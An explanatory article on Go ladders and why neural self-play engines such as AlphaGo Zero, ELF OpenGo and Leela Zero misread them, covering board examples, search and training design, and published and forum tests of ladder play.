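# Ladders and long-range reading errors in neural Go engines

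## What is a ladder, and how does a neural Go engine judge one?

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture them, and the player who holds more of the board at the end wins. A ladder is a tactic so basic that a Go proverb advises anyone who does not know ladders not to play. One player chases a few enemy stones diagonally across the board, threatening capture at every move, until the stones are captured at the edge or connect to a stone that lets them escape.

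The strongest Go players today are programs that combine a neural network with a search through possible moves. Several learned by playing against themselves, without human games, and went on to beat leading professionals while still getting ladders wrong, even though a ladder is about the easiest thing in Go to calculate. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that one such program won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, yet the program's ladder play remained unreliable.

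### One ladder, move by move

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group along the lines are its liberties. Diagonal contact does not count in either case. The opponent captures a whole group at once by filling its last liberty, and the stones come off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

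In this example, a black stone is on D4, with white stones on C4, D3, D5 and E3. (Columns run from A to T, without the letter I, and rows count up from 1 at the bottom.) White occupies three of the four points next to D4, so the black stone has one liberty, E4, and is in atari. Another black stone is on J11, five columns to the right and seven rows up. It is Black's turn.

Black extends to E4, forming a two-stone group with two liberties, E5 and F4. White plays F4, and Black takes the last liberty at E5, which gives the group two new ones, E6 and F5. White takes E6, Black F5, White G5, Black F6, White F7, Black G6. Each white move gives atari and each black move brings the group back to two liberties, so the black stones climb towards the upper right in a staircase with white stones along both sides. White has to pick the correct side each time. If White answers E4 with E5 instead of F4,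 Black extends to F4 and has three liberties (F3, F5 and G4), and White cannot put a group with three liberties in atari with a single move.

The chase continues in this way until White plays J10 on move 20. Black extends to K9, White gives atari from L9, and Black extends again to K10. In the diagram X is Black and O is White:

```
    A B C D E F G H J K L M
12  . . . . . . . . . . . .
11  . . . . . . . . X . . .
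10  . . . . . . . . O X . .
 9  . . . . . . . O X X O .
 8  . . . . . . O X X O . .
 7  . . . . . O X X O . . .
 6  . . . . O X X O . . . .
 5  . . . O X X O . . . . .
 4  . . O X X O . . . . . .
 3  . . . O O . . . . . . .
 2  . . . . . . . . . . . .
 1  . . . . . . . . . . . .
```

The white stone on J10 has black stones on three sides and only H10 open, so it is in atari. If White continues the chase at K11, Black captures J10 and the chased group escapes. If White saves J10 instead, Black uses the free move to run. Players call a stone like J11 a ladder breaker.

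Without the breaker on J11, the same 23 moves leave White's stone on J10 with a second liberty at J11, so Black cannot capture it and the ladder continues to the top right corner. White gives atari from S19 on move 56, Black extends to T18 and gains only one liberty, at T19, and White fills it on move 58, capturing thirty stones. Moving the breaker up just one point to J12, far from where the fight began, also reverses the result, because it then touches none of the stones in the chase and White still captures everything.

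Either player can lose heavily by misjudging a ladder. Black can lose thirty stones by running when the ladder works. If White chases a group that gets away, White is left with a string of thin stones with cutting points all along it. In the diagram, a black stone on D6 would put D5 and E6 in atari at once, and a black stone on G4 would do the same to F4 and G5. White can save only one of each pair. Players therefore work out in their heads whether a ladder works before the second or third move, and rarely play one out.

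### Why calculation settles it

Go players call this looking ahead "reading". Reading a ladder takes more patience than talent. Way to Go's *45 Kyu Problems*, a lesson for complete beginners, tells the pupil to keep making ataris as White tries to escape, and has solutions up to 19 moves long. A ladder across a full board can take more than 50 moves, but amateurs read those too because nearly every move is forced.

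The same method fits into a short computer program. GNU Go, an open-source program that does its reading with hand-written search routines, has a special one for ladders. Farneback (2001), in *reading patch*, a message to the program's other developers, set out its rules. It starts with a group that has exactly two liberties and with the attacker to move:

1. The attacker tries each of the two liberties, and no other move. Either one leaves the group with a single liberty.
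2. The defender tries every way out of atari. There are only two kinds: extending at the last liberty, or capturing a neighbouring enemy group that is itself in atari.
3. The program counts the group's liberties after the defender's move. With three or more, the attack has failed. With one, it has succeeded. With two, the program returns to step 1 from the new position.

If the defender has no legal move in step 2, the attack succeeds, and an illegal attacking move counts as a failure. The ladder works when at least one of the two ataris defeats every defence. (The routine has separate answers for ladders that depend on ko, a situation in which the rules forbid a player to recapture at once because the board would repeat.)

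The cutoff at three liberties keeps the search small. For captures in general, GNU Go is more cautious and treats a group as safe only at five liberties, at least near the start of its search. More than 16 moves deep, by default, it lowers the threshold to three, which is enough for reading ladders according to its manual. The dedicated ladder routine has no depth limit and follows every ladder to the end.

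The program can do this because a ladder is long but has few branches. In the D4 ladder without J11, White chooses between two ataris 28 times. Away from the edge, the wrong atari fails at Black's next move, when the group reaches three liberties, so the program examines only two positions before rejecting it. The right atari adds two more positions and continues the chase. The whole calculation is 58 moves deep but covers only a little more than a hundred positions.

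In ordinary Go, a player has up to 362 options at each turn (361 points and a pass), and a game typically lasts hundreds of moves. Tian and colleagues note that this is why the search methods that succeeded in chess made little progress in Go. From an empty board, the first four moves alone can be played in about 17 billion ways.

When the ladder routine reports a capture, Farneback guarantees that the defender can't escape, because the program has tried every reply. When it reports failure, it rules out only a ladder, and another technique may still capture the group.

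In *Ladders Are PSPACE-Complete*, Crâşmaru and Tromp (2001) proved that deciding whether a ladder works is, in general, among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof covers boards of any size and any arrangement of stones, including contrived ones. Saffidine (2018), in *Paper "Complexity of Go" by Robson*, a post to a computer Go mailing list, attributes the difficulty to the meaningful strategic choices that even ladders can contain. The calculation branches where both ataris are playable or where the defender can choose between captures, and the number of sequences to read grows very quickly when many such choices follow one another. Ladders in actual games seldom branch much, so the proof doesn't explain why a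 program would misread the D4 ladder.

### What the engine does instead

The engines that learned by self-play contain no such routine. They follow the design of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network that evaluates a position without looking ahead and a tree search that uses the network to look ahead. A training loop improves the network.

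The network receives a position as 17 grids of zeros and ones, each 19 by 19. Eight mark the stones of the player to move, now and at the seven previous steps. Eight more do the same for the opponent, and the last gives the colour to move. No grid marks liberties or ataris.

The first layer and most of the later ones are convolutions. A convolution computes a new number for each point of the board from the numbers at that point and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. AlphaGo Zero computes 256 such numbers per point in every layer, which gives the network room to keep track of many local properties at once. After the first convolution comes a stack of identical units called residual blocks, 19 in the smaller version of the network and 39 in the larger. If x stands for everything that enters a block, the block computes

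```
output = ReLU( x + F(x) )
```

Here F applies a 3×3 convolution, a rescaling step (batch normalisation), a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), a second 3×3 convolution and another rescaling. Because the block adds F(x) to its input, it can pass the input on almost unchanged and contribute only a correction, which makes very deep networks practical to train.

Two small sets of layers at the end turn the result into two outputs. The policy, written p, gives a probability to each of the 362 possible moves. The value, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win, where 1 means a certain win for the player to move.

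An engine could just play the move with the highest policy probability. Silver and colleagues tried this with their larger network, which reached an Elo rating of 3,055. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. With tree search, the same network reached 5,185. Most of the program's advantage over earlier programs therefore depends on looking ahead.

The search, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of positions that starts from the one on the board. It grows the tree through repeated descents, or playouts. Each playout begins at the top and picks one move after another until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. At every position s on the way down, it picks the move a with the largest sum

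```
Q(s, a) + U(s, a)

U(s, a) = c_puct × P(s, a) × √( Σ_b N(s, b) ) / ( 1 + N(s, a) )
```

This selection rule is a variant of one known as PUCT. Its symbols mean the following:

- N(s, a) is the number of earlier playouts that chose move a in position s, and Σ_b N(s, b) is the sum of those counts over all moves b available there.
- Q(s, a) is the average of the values that the network gave to the positions reached through a. It starts at zero.
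- P(s, a) is the probability that the policy gave to a when the search first evaluated s.
- c_puct is a constant that sets how much weight the second term gets. Silver and colleagues do not state their figure; Tian and colleagues used 1.5.

When a playout reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, producing a policy and a value. The policy supplies P for each move from that position. The search averages the value into Q for each move on the path that led there and raises each of those moves' counts N by one. AlphaGo Zero relies on the network's estimate alone, whereas older programs finished a playout by playing a fast, crude game to the end.

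Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. U is higher for moves with a high policy probability, and it shrinks as the search visits them. Suppose, for example, that a position has had 100 playouts, 60 of them through a favourite move with a policy probability of 50% and a Q of 0.10. With c_puct at 1.5, this move scores about 0.22. An unvisited move with a policy probability of 1% scores only 0.15, so the search doesn't try it yet. At 2% it would score 0.30 and get the next playout. The policy therefore strongly influences which moves the search examines and when.

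After the search, the engine gives each move at the root of the tree a probability π proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and τ is a temperature setting. When τ is 1, the engine plays moves in proportion to their visits. As τ approaches 0, the probability of playing the most visited move approaches 1.

Training starts from random weights, so the first games are nonsense. The program plays both sides, with 1,600 playouts for each move, and sets τ to 1 for the first 30 moves so that the games differ from one another. For further variety it mixes random noise into P at the top of the tree, at a weight of one quarter. From each position of a finished game it stores the search probabilities π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. A second process keeps adjusting the network's weights θ on positions drawn from the latest 500,000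 games, so as to reduce the loss

```
l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²
```

The first term pulls the value towards the actual results, the second pulls the policy towards the move probabilities from the search, and the last, with c set to 0.0001, discourages large weights. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over generating games.

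The loop works because search usually picks better moves than the policy alone. Training the policy to copy the search improves it, which in turn improves the next search, while training the value on game results teaches it to predict who wins. The smaller version of AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games over about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

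Silver and colleagues list all the Go knowledge they built into the program, and ladders are not on the list. The program has the rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game. It has a network whose layout matches the grid of the board. It also uses the fact that rotating or reflecting a position, or swapping the colours, changes nothing that matters except the bonus points White gets for moving second.

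The tree search follows the rules of Go, so it can play out a ladder move by move and handle every capture correctly. Its budget of 1,600 playouts is more than ten times the hundred-odd positions that the hand-written routine needs for the D4 ladder, but each playout adds only one position to the tree, and only P and Q steer it along the ladder. Both come from the network, which has no built-in procedure for counting liberties or for repeating a step until the group is caught or free. Programmers added a ladder solver by hand to some later engines, including KataGo. An engine without one has to learn to read ladders from its own games. AlphaGo Zero did so much later in training than it learned other basic knowledge of Go, which surprised its developers.

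## How late, and how well, did self-play programs learn ladders?

Human beginners learn ladders in their first lessons, but self-play programs learned Go in a different order. There is little published evidence of when these programs learned ladders. The main sources are one sentence from DeepMind about AlphaGo Zero and a 100-position test that Facebook's researchers ran on their own program, ELF OpenGo.

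### AlphaGo Zero: late, but how late?

Silver and colleagues report that, during training, AlphaGo Zero discovered openings, local tactics, life and death (whether a surrounded group can avoid capture), ko, the endgame, races between groups to capture each other, and strategic ideas such as influence and territory. It learned ladders (shicho in Japanese) only "much later in training". Silver and colleagues don't say after how many hours or games this happened, or describe a test for it.

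Silver and colleagues are far more precise about other knowledge than about ladders. They looked for five joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals often open with, in AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. They noted the hour at which each first appeared and plotted how often the program played it over the three days of training. They also published the openings of three games from different stages. After 3 hours, the program chased captures greedily, much like a human beginner. The game from hour 19 shows the fundamentals of life and death, influence and territory. At a steady pace, the program would have played about 1.3 million games by then. The game from hour 70 is balanced, with several fights and a complicated ko. A human pupil usually learns simple captures first, then ladders, and only then territory and influence.

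It is harder to date when a self-play program learned ladders than when it learned a joseki. A joseki is a fixed pattern, so a script can search game records for it and count how often it appears. Good players rarely play a ladder out, so a long ladder in a game record usually means that somebody misread it.

That is how DeepMind seems to have noticed the problem. After the paper came out, its first author, David Silver, answered questions on Reddit. One participant noted that the input to the 2016 version of AlphaGo included the results of ladder searches, and asked whether this avoided the problem. Silver replied that AlphaGo Zero, which had no such help, occasionally played ladders out across the whole board early in training, even when it already had "quite a sophisticated understanding of the rest of the game". He wrote that the fully trained program read all meaningful ladders correctly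 in the games the team had analysed.

Silver's reply is the best evidence that AlphaGo Zero eventually learned to read ladders well, but it is hard to judge how strong that evidence is. He does not say how many games the team analysed, what he counted as a meaningful ladder, or whether he meant the version trained for three days or the larger network trained for 40. Games between strong players may also contain very few difficult ladders.

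DeepMind released too few games from the 40-day run for outsiders to work out when the ladder errors stopped. *AlphaGo Zero*, a discussion on the Go forum Life in 19x19, quotes DeepMind's note on these games. DeepMind divided the run into 20 periods, and the best player from each period played one game against itself. If the periods were equally long, that is one game for every two days of training, and a game need not contain a ladder.

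### Twenty wins, with sudden drops

Facebook's researchers built ELF OpenGo as an open copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero trains in much the same way but drops the 400-game trial that each new AlphaGo Zero network had to pass. The researchers released their code, trained networks and self-play games, which made it possible to study ladders in some detail.

Their first version, which they call the prototype, dates from April 2018. It had 20 blocks and 224 filters (numbers per point in each layer). The researchers changed the code while the network was training, so nobody can reproduce it exactly. The prototype played five games each against Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. According to the project's documentation (Facebook, 2018), it led 14 to 0 in April and finished at 20 to 0.

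The conditions favoured the professionals in some respects. They had unlimited time and a significant financial incentive to win, while the program took about 50 seconds per move, enough for roughly 80,000 playouts, and did not search during its opponent's turn. According to PyTorch's *Releases*, the notes to the published game records, the program used a weaker network and only 20,000 playouts per move in the first two games.

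Tian and colleagues plotted the network's value after every move in eight of the games, two for each professional. In some games the value suddenly drops. Such a drop suggests that the program had misjudged the position shortly before, since only a stone or two has been added and the search could have considered those moves in advance. Tian and colleagues attribute the drops to various weaknesses and give the exploitation of ladders as their example. The professionals gained an advantage at these moments but could not keep it.

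The graph is only weak evidence of a ladder problem, because it does not show which drops came from ladders. In *Elf OpenGo paper released*, another discussion on Life in 19x19, a 4-dan amateur who posts as Uberdude returned to a ladder from the fourth professional game. The ladder worked, so the side under attack should not have tried to run. An updated version of the prototype chose to run anyway. A network that Facebook had since trained from scratch did not, at least after a few thousand playouts in another engine, Leela Zero. Uberdude saw the losing move come up briefly at a lower count, and he thought a search of around 1,600 playouts might still choose it.

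### A hundred ladders

The only published test that tracks a self-play program's ladder play through training used that newer network, which has 20 blocks and 256 filters, like the smaller AlphaGo Zero. Its training ran for about 16 days on 2,000 graphics processors and generated some 20 million self-play games, with 1,600 playouts per move.

Meanwhile, a separate machine trained the network on 1.5 million minibatches of 2,048 positions each, adjusting the network's weights once after each minibatch. Tian and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustment, to 0.01 for the first 500,000 minibatches, 0.001 for the next 500,000 and 0.0001 for the rest. Reducing the rate during training is common practice because large adjustments make fast progress at first and smaller ones allow finer corrections later.

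The ladder positions came from 100 games the prototype had played on the Computer Go Server, where programs play each other online. Tian and colleagues chose games that contained ladders and took from each the position in which the ladder was decisive. They rotated and reflected each position to get eight versions, or 800 in total.

They ran these positions through the engine at successive stages of training, first with 1,600 playouts per move, as in self-play, and then with 6,400. They recorded how often it chose a "mistake move", a move that showed it was vulnerable to the ladder. In the one example they illustrate, the engine plays Black and starts a ladder that it wrongly evaluates as good for itself.

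Tian and colleagues present the results as a graph, with the mistake rate on a scale marked from 0 to 0.6, and give no percentages in the text. The graph shows that the mistake rate rose and fell considerably during training. Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate stayed the same, got worse after each reduction, and then recovered. The larger search generally made fewer mistakes, but even late in training the engine still made some mistakes at both search settings.

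By then the network was very strong. Its accuracy at predicting human professionals' moves had levelled off at about 46% after about 125,000 minibatches, a twelfth of the way through training. It matched the prototype's strength after about a million minibatches, and by the end of training it won 60% of games against it. Tian and colleagues conclude that the network never fully mastered ladders and suspect that its convolutional design led it to memorise specific situations.

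Extra playouts seem to improve the engine's ladder reading only modestly compared with its play in general. Tian and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of playouts adds about 200 Elo points. Going from 1,600 to 6,400 is two doublings, which should add around 400 points, enough to win about ten games out of eleven against the same network with the smaller search. At 6,400 playouts, the engine still got some of the ladders wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that ladder errors by Go engines in general are most common early in training and with little search, but still occur with thousands of playouts per move.

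I would be more careful with the setbacks after the learning rate fell. Tian and colleagues lowered the rate only twice, both times in the same training run, and each time they also stopped and restarted the training system. We therefore cannot use the graph to separate the effect of the lower rate from any effect of the restart. They offer no explanation for the setbacks. The network's general strength also varied a lot during training, even against much weaker opponents, and lowering the learning rate did not make it steadier, so some of the variation in ladder play may have little to do with ladders specifically.

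### What the test can and cannot measure

The mistake rate does not measure how often ELF OpenGo misread ladders in ordinary games. All the positions came from moments in the prototype's games when a ladder mattered. Good readers rarely play out a losing ladder, so in many of these games one player had probably already made a mistake, which would make the positions harder than average. The collection also omits any kind of ladder that did not come up in the prototype's games. However, the tested network started from random weights and learned from its own games, so it did not simply inherit the prototype's errors.

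One hundred positions is also a small sample. If an engine misplayed 20% of all such ladders, the error rate measured on a random sample of 100 would typically be off by about four percentage points in either direction. The rotated and reflected copies do not make the estimate much more precise, because they repeat the same 100 problems. They are still useful because a convolutional network may treat a position and its mirror image differently, so an engine may solve a ladder in one corner and fail in another. The small sample matters less for comparisons over time, because every version of the network faced the same positions.

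A more basic difficulty is that the test scores a single move. An engine is not marked wrong if it avoids a losing ladder only because it prefers a big move elsewhere, without having read the ladder, or if it begins a ladder correctly and goes wrong ten moves later. An engine that starts a bad ladder and gives up after two moves gets the same mark as one that carries on to the far corner and loses thirty stones. The score also combines two errors, chasing a group that will escape and running with a group that will be captured. Because the policy, value and search together produce the move, the score cannot be used to tell which was at fault.

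These limits matter for a disagreement between the two companies. Facebook AI (2019), announcing the new network, wrote that ELF OpenGo never fully masters ladders, "like AlphaZero", and partly blamed the tree search. For DeepMind's programs, it cites only the remark that they learned ladders late, and Silver had said that the finished AlphaGo Zero read them correctly. Both companies could be right about their own program. Silver was talking about games that AlphaGo Zero had played, whereas Facebook's researchers picked out positions in which a ladder was decisive, and an engine might read ladders correctly in its games but still fail in some of those positions. AlphaGo Zero may also have been better at ladders. Running the 100 positions through it would help to settle this, but Silver said in the same Reddit session that the code was too intricate to release.

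Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, collected about 1.66 million ladder positions from games on Tygem, an online Go server, with equal numbers of successful and failed escapes. They froze the weights of a trained network with 10 residual blocks and trained a probe, a small predictor that takes the network's internal values as input, to predict without search whether the chased group would escape. On 166,500 separate test positions, the probe was right 59.15% of the time. Accuracy was 80.01% with a second network, in which three of the ten blocks were Transformer blocks that let every point on the board draw directly on every other.

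The 59% score indicates that the network held some information about ladders, but not enough for a reliable answer. The probe's output runs from −1 for capture to 1 for escape, and Ju and colleagues counted anything between −0.5 and 0.5 as wrong, so a probe that found no useful information would tend to stay near zero and score far below 50%. The network had half as many blocks as ELF OpenGo and had learned from a million games between strong human players, so its result doesn't show how well self-play teaches ladders. It suggests, though, that replacing self-play with human games would not be enough to fix the problem.

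## What did Leela Zero get wrong when it met ladders in play?

Facebook's test and the probe by Ju and colleagues both used positions that researchers chose. Some of the best-documented ladder mistakes in ordinary games come from Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero that anyone could run at home.

Leela Zero's documentation describes the program as a fairly faithful reimplementation of DeepMind's design. DeepMind had not released its trained network, and the project estimated that one ordinary computer would need about 1,700 years to reproduce it. Volunteers therefore ran self-play games in the background on their own computers, which uploaded the results to a central server. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the code repository to 24 October 2017, within a week of AlphaGo Zero's publication.

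Leela Zero's network receives 18 grids instead of AlphaGo Zero's 17. The extra one corrects a small flaw in AlphaGo Zero's design that made the edge of the board easier to detect for Black than for White. The other grids are the same as AlphaGo Zero's, and none of them marks liberties or ladders.

### From 5 blocks to 40

The project started with a small network, which generates games quickly and makes it easier to start again after a bug. According to *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), a thread on Life in 19x19, the network had 5 residual blocks and 64 filters in early January 2018. By 26 January it had grown to 6 blocks and 128 filters.

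Versions with 10 blocks and then 15 followed. Volunteers had also trained networks with 20 blocks, but the project held these back at first. In another forum thread, *Leela Zero*, one contributor explained that the 20-block networks were much stronger than the 10-block ones but slower, so in the same time the search examined fewer positions and the engine played no better.

The project later moved to 20 blocks, and then to 40. Volunteers numbered the networks in order of release, and #157 was the last with 15 blocks. In *LZ's progression*, a user matched it against the 40-block #183 around the end of September 2018. With equal thinking time, #183 won only 11 games to 9, using about 800 visits per move to #157's 2,800.

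### Ladders in games

In January 2018, a contributor to *Leela Zero Stuck* who posts as Aram reported that an older Leela Zero network already held a 4-dan rank on Fox, a Go server, after more than 200 games against people. Aram also cited a game between two Leela Zero networks as a sign that they had learned to use ladder breakers. On move 51, Black had placed a stone in the path of a ladder about eight points long, but a 5-dan amateur replied that the stone did not break the ladder. Uberdude, the amateur who had examined ELF OpenGo's ladder against a professional, thought the networks had learned where ladder breakers usually go without reading whether they work.

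On 9 January, Uberdude posted an Online Go Server game in which Leela Zero had "ladder troubles" against a human. Another player suggested the cause was "mutual blindness", meaning that neither side in self-play can read whether a ladder works, so neither learns to do so from the other's moves.

Ten months later, a network three times as deep was still making such mistakes. In *LeelaZero adventures on Fox*, Uberdude described running #157 on a home computer in November 2018 and relaying its moves to the server by hand, usually after about 5,000 playouts. If a ladder mistake seemed likely, Uberdude gave the engine extra time but didn't correct its choice.

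Leela Zero easily beat 3-dan and 5-dan players. Then, playing White against a 7-dan, it reached a common corner sequence in which White has two main options around move 19. White can play in the corner or cut, but the cut is good only if White can then capture a black stone in a ladder. Here the ladder did not work. A beginner who had learned to read ladders would follow the chase to its end, see Black escape, and play in the corner.

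Leela Zero still chose the ladder after 15,000 playouts. In its predicted line, Black ignored the atari and played in the corner, and White then captured the stone. Black extended instead. Leela Zero at first favoured continuing the ladder, but its search soon found that this failed, and it accepted a bad local result. About a dozen moves later it was winning again.

Leela Zero repeated the mistake in the same corner sequence, but this time its opponent, an 8-dan, kept the advantage and won. This was the account's first real loss, though the ladder was not the only cause. Uberdude misclicked a move while Leela Zero was catching up, which lowered Leela Zero's estimated chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Uberdude had seen the same ladder mistake go unpunished in Leela Zero's training games.

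ELF OpenGo was much stronger than Leela Zero for a time. Facebook (2018) reported in May that ELF OpenGo had won 198 of 200 games against Leela Zero, with 50 seconds per move for each side. Even so, *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go*, a paper on improving the value output, notes that ELF OpenGo, like Leela Zero, sometimes plays a ladder that does not work and loses the game as a result. According to Uberdude, Leela Zero tended to start ladders that failed, while ELF OpenGo tended to play stones that a ladder could capture.

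### Twenty-eight runs on one corner

In *How LZ reads out ladders* (2020), an Australian 3-dan amateur who posts as xela tested seven Leela Zero networks on the same ladder. They had between 5 and 40 blocks, and each got 2,000 playouts per position. The diagram shows the version in which the ladder fails, with Black as X, White as O and White to play:

```
    A B C D E F G H J K L M N O P Q R S T
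19  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
18  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
17  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . X . .
16  . . . O . . . . . . . . . . . X . . .
15  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
14  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
13  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
12  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
11  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
10  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
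 9  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 8  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 7  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 6  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 5  . . X O O . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 4  . . X X O X . . . . . . . . . O . . .
 3  . . . O X O . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 2  . . . X X O . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 1  . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
```

White can play G4 to put the black stone on F4 in atari. If Black runs to F5, the ladder continues towards the upper right until move 42, counting G4 as move 1, when Black plays Q15, connects to the black stone on Q16 and escapes. White should therefore not start the ladder, and H3 is probably the best move.

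In the other version, White holds the upper right corner, with stones on P17 and R16, and the ladder works. White should play G4, and Black should give up the stone and play elsewhere. Another forum member found two professional games, from 1941 and 2001, with nearly the same position. In both, White gave atari, Black played elsewhere and White captured the stone.

For each version, xela tested whether White would start the ladder and whether Black would run once White had started it. Testing seven networks on four decisions took 28 runs. The table shows the results for White's decision. The policy figures are the probabilities each network gave to G4 before any search.

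| Network | Blocks | Policy for G4, ladder works | Policy for G4, ladder fails | Playouts on G4, ladder fails | Move chosen, ladder fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | C3 |
| #57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | C3 |
| #91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | C6 |
| #116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | G4 (mistake) |
| #157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | G4 (mistake) |
| #173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | G4 (mistake) |
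| #258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | H3 |

The policies of the six smaller networks hardly distinguished the two ladders. The probability each gave G4 changed by at most five percentage points, and five of the six gave the move a slightly higher probability when it was a mistake. Only #258 clearly distinguished the two. Its search never tried running with the black stone when the ladder worked, whereas the 20-block #173 searched it for 29 playouts before rejecting it.

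Only networks #57, #91 and #258 got all four decisions right. The other four gave the same answers whether or not the ladder worked. #45 never started the ladder as White and always ran as Black, so it was right only in the version where the ladder fails. #116, #157 and #173 always started it and never ran, which fits Uberdude's remark that Leela Zero tended to start ladders that failed.

The small networks #57 and #91 succeeded by searching. When the ladder failed, #57 needed slightly more than 500 playouts to rate C3 above G4. The value output helped these networks little, even late in a ladder. In one line, #91 had played the working ladder almost to the end and White could capture 22 stones on the next move, but its value output still gave Black a 69% chance of winning. After the capture, it gave White 100%.

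The 10-block #116 searched the failing ladder only briefly. Its policy gave Black's run to F5 a probability of 6%, far less than it gave two moves in other corners, and the move received 34 playouts. These followed the chase only as far as move 21, halfway to the ladder breaker, where the value output gave White a 79% chance of winning.

### Did 40 blocks solve the problem?

xela wondered whether a bigger network was all that Leela Zero had needed, and added that this would take many more positions to establish. These were informal tests of one corner shape, with two arrangements of the rest of the board, so the 28 runs amount to very few ladders. They show that #258 could judge this ladder almost without search, but not that its depth was the reason.

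The networks differed in training as well as depth. Networks #45 and #57 both had five blocks, but #45 failed two of the decisions and #57 failed none. #258 came much later than #173, after many more self-play games, and the project had also begun to train on games by ELF OpenGo. According to *Leela Zero progress thread*, one strong early 40-block network learned from a mixture of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo games.

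Some evidence from the Fox games suggests that depth alone was not enough. A user in Uberdude's thread recalled that #157 and the early 40-block networks consistently made the same mistake in that corner, while later 40-block networks seemed to have corrected it. Uberdude then tried the position on #157 and on #188, one of the later 40-block networks. After two minutes, #157 had spent about 2,400 playouts on the cut and 602 on the correct move in the corner. #188 took a minute and a half to favor the corner, by 265 playouts to 236. #188 did better than #157 but was slower than #258, which found the move immediately in xela's test.

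A fairer test of depth would compare networks of different depths trained on the same games. Varying the training while keeping the depth fixed would also help. According to *New networks 20 blocks* (2019), volunteers had a 20-block network stronger than #173 by September 2019, but xela did not include it in the test. If it had passed, training would have been the more likely explanation for #173's failure.

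It is also unclear whether #258 had traced the path of the ladder. In xela's two versions, the ladder always favours the player with stones in the upper right, so a network could have learned that simpler rule instead. Uberdude proposed shifting the upper-right black stones left, one point at a time, to see whether the network detected when they stopped breaking the ladder, but the thread ends without a result.

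### Ladders that begin later in a variation

All 28 runs were also easier than real games because the ladder was already the main question on the board. In a game, the engine also has to judge ladders that would begin several moves into a line it is considering. It may give such a line only a few playouts, so an engine that passes the test could still make mistakes there, as xela pointed out.

Dave Sigaty, a 6-dan amateur in Japan, posted an example in the same thread. He used #266, another 40-block network, and the version in which the ladder works. White plays G4, and Black replies at P15, a point on the ladder's path. This breaks the ladder, so Black threatens to run with the stone on F4. White can prevent this by playing F5 to capture the stone.

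At first #266 alternated between F5 and Q14, a move near the new black stone. By about 100,000 playouts it ranked Q14 clearly ahead, although Q14 does not make the ladder work again. Sigaty let it run to 1.3 million playouts, and it still ranked Q14 first. It had searched Black's run to F5 in reply only three times. When he played Q14 and F5 on the board, White's estimated chance of winning fell within 2,000 playouts.

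The running move that Leela Zero #266 had neglected was only two moves ahead. A 15-block version of KataGo with an added ladder solver handled the same position in 252 playouts.

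## Why did tree search and self-play leave the error in place?

A shortage of playouts can't fully explain an oversight that remains after 1.3 million of them. Facebook AI argued that Monte Carlo tree search is probabilistic, so it is unlikely to pick every correct move in a long ladder, even when each one is likely.

Facebook gives no figures, but if the search picked each correct move with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it would pick 30 in a row about 4% of the time (0.9^30). At 99% per move, it would do so about 74% of the time.

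### Does the search pick moves at random?

The argument applies to older Go programs, which finished each playout with a fast, partly random game. In such a game, one missed move by either side spoils a ladder. The argument doesn't apply to engines built like AlphaGo Zero, because they don't play these games.

Inside the tree, the engines always take the move with the highest Q + U, so they do not skip a move one time in ten because the network gives it a 90% probability. The *Alphazero Primer*, in the documentation of the AlphaZero-based chess engine Lc0, gives the same rule. Apart from the noise in self-play, the randomness comes from AlphaGo Zero rotating or reflecting each position at random before evaluating it, which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes.

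In the 2020 forum thread *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, xela recorded every step of a Leela Zero search on a tactical problem. The policy assigned 45% to the top first move and 29% to the runner-up. The first 13 playouts all went through the top move. If each playout's first move were drawn at random from the policy's probabilities, that would happen about once in 32,000 searches. Another poster mapped a search by network #258 and found that the search was mostly depth first, with occasional returns to earlier branches.

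A forced line can therefore get one move deeper with every playout. Suppose the policy gives each move in a 40-move line a probability of 90%, and the value output rates every position as even. If ten other moves share the remaining 10% equally at each turn, the search never leaves the line and reaches the end in 40 playouts. If one other move has the whole 10% at each turn, some playouts go to that move instead, and reaching the end takes 375. A search that picked moves at random according to the policy's probabilities would need about 670 on average.

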